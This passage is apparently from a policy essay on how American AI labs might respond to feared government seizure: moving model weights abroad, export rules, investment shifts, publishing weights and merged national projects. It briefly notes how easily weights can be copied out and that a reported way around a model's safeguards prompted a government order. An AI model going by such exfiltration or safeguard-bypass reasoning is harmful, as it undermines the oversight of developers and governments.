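| Customer contracts | Usually only if the customer agrees | No | Once a rival has a better model | Customers |
| Shares | On paper, within a day | No | On the first news of a seizure | Large investors |

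Model weights are the easiest asset to move. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the largest openly available models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could send them abroad in about 13 minutes. Training also leaves many copies, because a lab runs the model on many machines at once and keeps saving versions of it. Barnett concludes that nobody can yet verify that a developer has deleted every copy. A developer could also extract its own weights from secure hardware much more easily than an outsider could.

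Among the earlier cases, Bacardi's yeast is the closest parallel to model weights. The company sent yeast abroad before its employees killed the stock in Cuba. A lab could easily send a copy of its weights abroad. Destroying the copies left behind would be harder, because some might survive on a cloud company's machines, and the government would have no reason to believe that they were gone.

Unlike yeast, weights also lose their value quickly. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model cost $1 billion to train, a rival could match it a year later for about $330 million on the lowest estimate and $17 million on the highest. The range is too wide to plan with, but even at the low end, a lab in exile would have to train a new model soon. It could run the old one on a small cluster of chips,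 but it might need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a successor.

US export law no longer has a rule specifically for AI model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export classification, 4E091, for private weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department formally removed the classification on 19 November 2026. General prohibitions still apply, such as those on supplying blacklisted companies, but a lab doesn't ordinarily need a licence to send its weights to a subsidiary in Ireland.

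The US government can restrict foreign access to a single company's models by sending it a letter. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could have access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that day. A second letter two weeks later exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, and Fable returned to international users on 1 July.

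Woodward and Rogoyski write that the letter stretched existing doctrine, which had not generally treated foreign use of software running in the United States as an export. Sending model weights abroad fits the ordinary meaning of an export much better, so a letter forbidding that would probably be easier to defend in court. A lab that wanted to move its weights lawfully would have to do so before receiving such a letter.

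Data centres are the part of a lab most like a mine, because nobody can move the buildings or the power lines. The chips can move, like the drilling rigs that oil companies took out of Canada, but the lab often doesn't own them, and it can't ship another company's chips abroad. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026), a polemical essay, describes how Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, while also selling them computing. Microsoft and Amazon have very large American businesses to protect, so they would probably side with the government or stay out of the dispute.

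The rule of November 2026 also penalizes a lab that moves its head office to certain countries. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in the United States, provided the exporter reports the shipments. An American lab can therefore build in Singapore without a chip licence, but would need one if it and its parent moved their headquarters there. The text of the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), lets the Commerce Secretary add other countries to the list after consulting other officials. The aim is to keep chips from reaching China, but the Secretary could use the same power to penalize a lab's move to almost any country.

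Staff can leave more freely than chips can be moved. California, where several of the largest labs are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. China discouraged two Manus executives from travelling, but a government cannot easily make researchers productive against their will. Barnett notes that few people can advance the most capable models, so losing even one team could matter, though the government would also notice the loss quickly.

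Woodward and Rogoyski, citing Stanford University's AI Index, report that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, including 80 percent in 2025. This makes the researchers already there harder to replace, but it doesn't show that they are leaving.

Code is as easy to copy as weights, and a lab that fled abroad might need it more, because it includes the methods for training the next model. Grogan argues that most training data comes from the public internet, so a new owner could collect it again. Records of how customers use a model are harder to replace, but privacy law and customer contracts limit where a lab can send them.

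Contracts alone offer little protection. Most of Anthropic's customers had no contractual remedy when it switched off two models in June. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to identify every tool that relied on those models and prepare to switch it to another. Customers that can switch this easily have little reason to follow a lab abroad or defend it at home.

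Shares are easy to sell, but selling them doesn't move the lab. A foreign buyer would still own part of an American company. If the purchase gave the buyer control, the government could review it on national security grounds.

### How a worried lab would change its plans

Fear of seizure should discourage spending on data centres before it discourages spending on training. Suppose a lab can spend 100 on a data centre that brings in 30 a year for five years, or on a training run that brings in 136 after one year. At 5 percent interest and with no seizure risk, each is worth about 130 today. If the government might take the lab without compensation, the data centre is worth less than it cost once the risk passes about 9 percent a year, while the training run is still worth its cost until the risk reaches about 23 percent.

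A worried lab would therefore keep training but avoid long commitments at home. It would rent chips on short leases or put new data centres abroad. Oil companies in Venezuela did something similar after 1958, cutting investment while they went on pumping. Renting would not remove the risk, because the cloud company would have to build the data centre and would charge more if it also feared expropriation. If a lab cancelled long-lived American projects as a takeover bill advanced, while it was still short of computing, that would suggest it was acting on this fear. So would new capacity in countries with no advantage in electricity, customers or subsidies.

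Faster cashing-in would be harder to see in a lab's sales than in an oil company's output. An oil company can leave oil in the ground to wait for a better price, but a lab already has good reason to sell access to a model at once, because the cost of matching the model falls by at least two-thirds in a year. A lab's cashing-in would be easier to see in money leaving the business, like Penn-Mex's special payment to its shareholders. Labs have little spare cash for dividends, so founders and employees would more likely sell their own shares. A rise in these share sales relative to the money the lab raises for itself would be a sign of cashing-in, particularly if the lab also cut long-term research.

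The owners could also transfer title, as Paribas did with shares in its Swiss bank. A lab could assign its brand, patents and the copyright in its code to a foreign company and license them back. The government could still run the models in the United States, because the staff and chips would stay there. But the transfer might let the former owners sue if the merged body tried to do business in Europe, much as Bacardi kept its name in other countries. As with ExxonMobil's Dutch holding company, the owners would have to act before a dispute began. If a transfer to a foreign affiliate saved no tax and served no local business, that would suggest the owners expected expropriation.

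A lab might concentrate essential know-how in a few people, preferably outside the country, as Anaconda did in its New York office. For example, a foreign office might be the only one that knew how to carry out some step in training. The June letter shows a weakness in this plan, because the government could forbid the American staff to share a model with foreign colleagues. Concentrating know-how would also be an ambiguous sign that a lab expected expropriation, since labs already have good reason to limit who knows their methods, which rivals and foreign governments want to steal.

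Kennecott gave foreign lenders and customers something to lose from expropriation. A lab could do the same by taking foreign investment and prepaid foreign contracts, ideally with a right to a refund if the government took control. The June order was a small test of how much foreign customers can help. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight, and Fable came back 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off. But it had tighter safeguards, and reports suggest that a way around the old ones had prompted the order, so the new safeguards explain the reversal at least as well as foreign complaints do. The clearest sign of a Kennecott strategy would be contracts that let foreign customers cancel or claim compensation after a change of control.

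### Publishing the weights

The responses so far are meant to leave the owner with something the government lacks. Publishing the weights instead gives the model to everybody. The government can still use it but can no longer decide who else does. The owner also loses exclusive control, because any company with enough chips can sell the same model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that developers lose control once they publish weights, and Barnett rates the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

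None of the seven historical cases closely matches publication. Bacardi kept its own supply of yeast and denied it to Cuba, whereas publication would leave the government's copy intact and destroy most of the value of the owner's copy.

Fear of expropriation would therefore not lead an owner who cares only about money to publish a model. Suppose exclusive control of the model is worth 100 to the lab, and there is a 90 percent chance that the government will take it without compensation. Keeping the model private is still worth 10 on average, while publishing it is worth nothing. If the government would pay half the model's value in compensation, keeping it private is worth 55.

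A founder might also publish the weights because they think a government monopoly on advanced AI would be worse than letting everyone have it. An employee with access to the weights might do the same without the owner's consent. A lab could also threaten to publish to deter a takeover, but the threat would be dangerous because it would give the government reason to act at once, as Cárdenas did when the oil companies stopped work in 1938.

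Publishing a model's weights would do much more damage to a government that was merging the labs to contain a dangerous model, or to keep it from rivals, than to one that wanted dependable use of the model. Grogan argues that open weights suit a government that wants dependable use, since no supplier can withdraw them or attach conditions.

The law on publishing model weights is unsettled. The export classification that the Commerce Department removed never covered openly published weights. The department might try to stop a release with another letter, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US constitution. If they do, requiring a licence to publish them would face a serious legal challenge. The upload would take hours, so it could be finished months before the dispute was resolved. If a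 lab that has always kept its best model private published it during a fight over a takeover, that would be a strong signal, unless a competitor's release gave the lab a commercial reason to publish.

### Reasons to keep investing

A lab's constant need for new models may keep the bargain from becoming obsolete. A government that seized a lab would get models that rivals could match cheaply within a year or so, and it would need the same researchers to build better ones. It would be in the same position as the car plant that depends on its parent for next year's design, which fits Kobrin's findings on high-technology firms. If officials understand this, they have good reason to bargain with the labs instead of seizing them. The labs would then have less reason to fear seizure or to run down their assets.

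The argument is good, but the protection it describes is more for researchers than for shareholders. A foreign car maker's engineers work outside the country that might seize its factory, whereas the American government could offer jobs to most of an American lab's staff. A government project with plenty of chips and competitive pay might keep many of them.

The argument also assumes that people will keep doing the research. Barnett describes AI companies as racing to automate it. If they succeed, much of the know-how will be in the weights and code, which a government can copy, so the owner will have less to withhold. With a model that can build its successor, a government could gain power much faster than Vernon's host governments did.

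Competition is another reason to doubt that a lab would cut spending. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of staying at the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. A lab that kept its budget level for two years would have between a quarter and a twelfth of what it needed. Its customers could switch to other models, including Chinese ones with published weights. British and American government testers found in July 2026 that one of these, Kimi K3, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. The leading American models averaged 28.5. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that the gap is real but narrowing.

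In the data centre example, a 10 percent risk of seizure makes the project worth 97, so the lab loses about 3 by building it. It should still build if not building would lose it customers worth more than 3 in expected profit. The labs might all be better off if they slowed down together, but competition law makes that hard, and Chinese labs face a different government. Oil companies in Mexico failed to agree on a similar slowdown in 1920. I expect competition to keep total spending high, so fear of seizure would mostly affect where labs build and how long they commit for.

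Some owners may even want the government to buy them out. According to Grogan, investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026, and by September the figure under discussion was about $2 trillion. An investor from March 2025 who sold at that price would have made about thirty times the original stake, ignoring new shares issued since. Woodward and Rogoyski call the labs commercially fragile because they borrow far ahead of their earnings and depend on continued market confidence. An owner who doubts that this confidence will last would have good reason to sell to a government paying the market price.

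Owners who expected a buyout at market value would want their lab to look as valuable as possible on the day of the valuation, so they would build more, hire more and release impressive models instead of running it down. But two trillion dollars for one lab is more than a third of what the federal government collects in a year, so Congress would be tempted to pay less than market value. The prospect of a low offer would then reduce the lab's market value before any purchase, as the threat of expropriation may have done to Mexican Eagle's shares.

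A lab's leaders and its investors may also want different things. Bolt (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*, reports that Dario Amodei is uneasy about private control of AI and has suggested joint governance, though he does not want the government to have sole control. A chief executive with that view might negotiate the terms of a merger that shareholders would prefer to fight. His preference for joint control suggests he would still resist a complete takeover.

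### What labs have done so far

American labs have built abroad, but the circumstances don't suggest flight. In 2025 OpenAI announced large data centres with partners in Abu Dhabi and Norway. It coordinated the Abu Dhabi project with the US government, which a company trying to escape that government would be unlikely to do. Labs are also drawn abroad by Norway's cheap hydroelectric power, the Gulf states' money, and the many foreign customers who want their data kept nearby. Opposition at home is another motive. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey in which American opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months.

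Most AI chips are still in American data centres, according to Barnett, but labs may not stay free to build elsewhere. Hale (2026), in *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*, reported in November that President Trump was looking to ban American companies from building AI data centres in other countries. A lab that expected such a ban would have reason to start foreign projects sooner even if it did not fear a seizure, which would make any rush abroad in the coming months harder to interpret.

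The evidence on cashing-in is mixed. Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May 2026 and has since filed to sell shares to the public. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*, takes the filing as a sign that the company is worried about its regulatory future. American law requires companies selling shares to the public to list the risks they face, so the warnings in the filing prove little on their own. A listing would make it easier for early investors and employees to sell their shares, which fits the prediction. But it would also raise money for computing, and a company expecting expropriation would not want to put that money into American data centres.

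Labs have also raised money from foreign governments' investment funds. Abu Dhabi's MGX invested in OpenAI in 2024, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in 2025. These investors could complain to Washington if it seized the labs without paying. But the labs needed more capital than almost any private company had ever raised, which is enough to explain the deals even if the labs did not fear seizure.

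American labs have published some weights too. Grogan mentions Meta's Llama models, which began in 2023, and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Meta was behind its rivals at the time and could weaken them by giving away something close to what they sold. OpenAI kept its best models private. According to Vagle, the leading American labs have traditionally kept their weights private and sold access through their own servers.

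The June order is the most direct evidence of how a lab behaves when the government asserts control. Anthropic thought the government's concern was narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for it, yet it complied within hours, even though this seriously harmed its customers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of the customers for their most advanced systems. Anthropic went to court in its dispute with the Pentagon. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restrictions on their work, as they already do against regulation. Companies will probably try lobbying and lawsuits first because they cost far less than moving a lab. No leading American lab is known to have moved its legal home abroad.

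### Plans for a merged project

Published plans for a single national or allied project contain little about labs that do not want to join. The most cooperative plan, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. It would start with a pilot, expand gradually if the pilot went well, and then "fold in remaining projects". The main incentive to join is access to advanced chips. Belfield also suggests that governments could stop a company that refused to follow safety rules from accumulating large numbers of chips.

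Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. The early phases would give a lab that wanted to remain independent a long warning, much as the 1983 deadline did for Venezuela's oil companies. The offer of chips would also appeal least to the labs that already had the most computing power, the same labs the project would most need.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) starts after the government has taken control. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, might allow such control without literal nationalization. The president could require companies to accept government contracts and control the distribution of materials and services. If the project took most of the available computing power, nobody outside it could train a leading model.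 Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that people dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

The report also recommends preparing for the theft of weights. Such a plan would have to cover the labs' former owners and staff, who could copy the weights more easily than a foreign spy could. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) treat company cooperation as an open research question and ask how a national project could bring in other developers at home and abroad.

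A government that took control of the chips would defeat several of the responses described earlier. Weights copied abroad would become outdated because the lab couldn't train a successor, and a foreign holding company would own the brand but have nothing new to sell. But the researchers could still resign, as many of Chuquicamata's supervisors did after the 1970 election.
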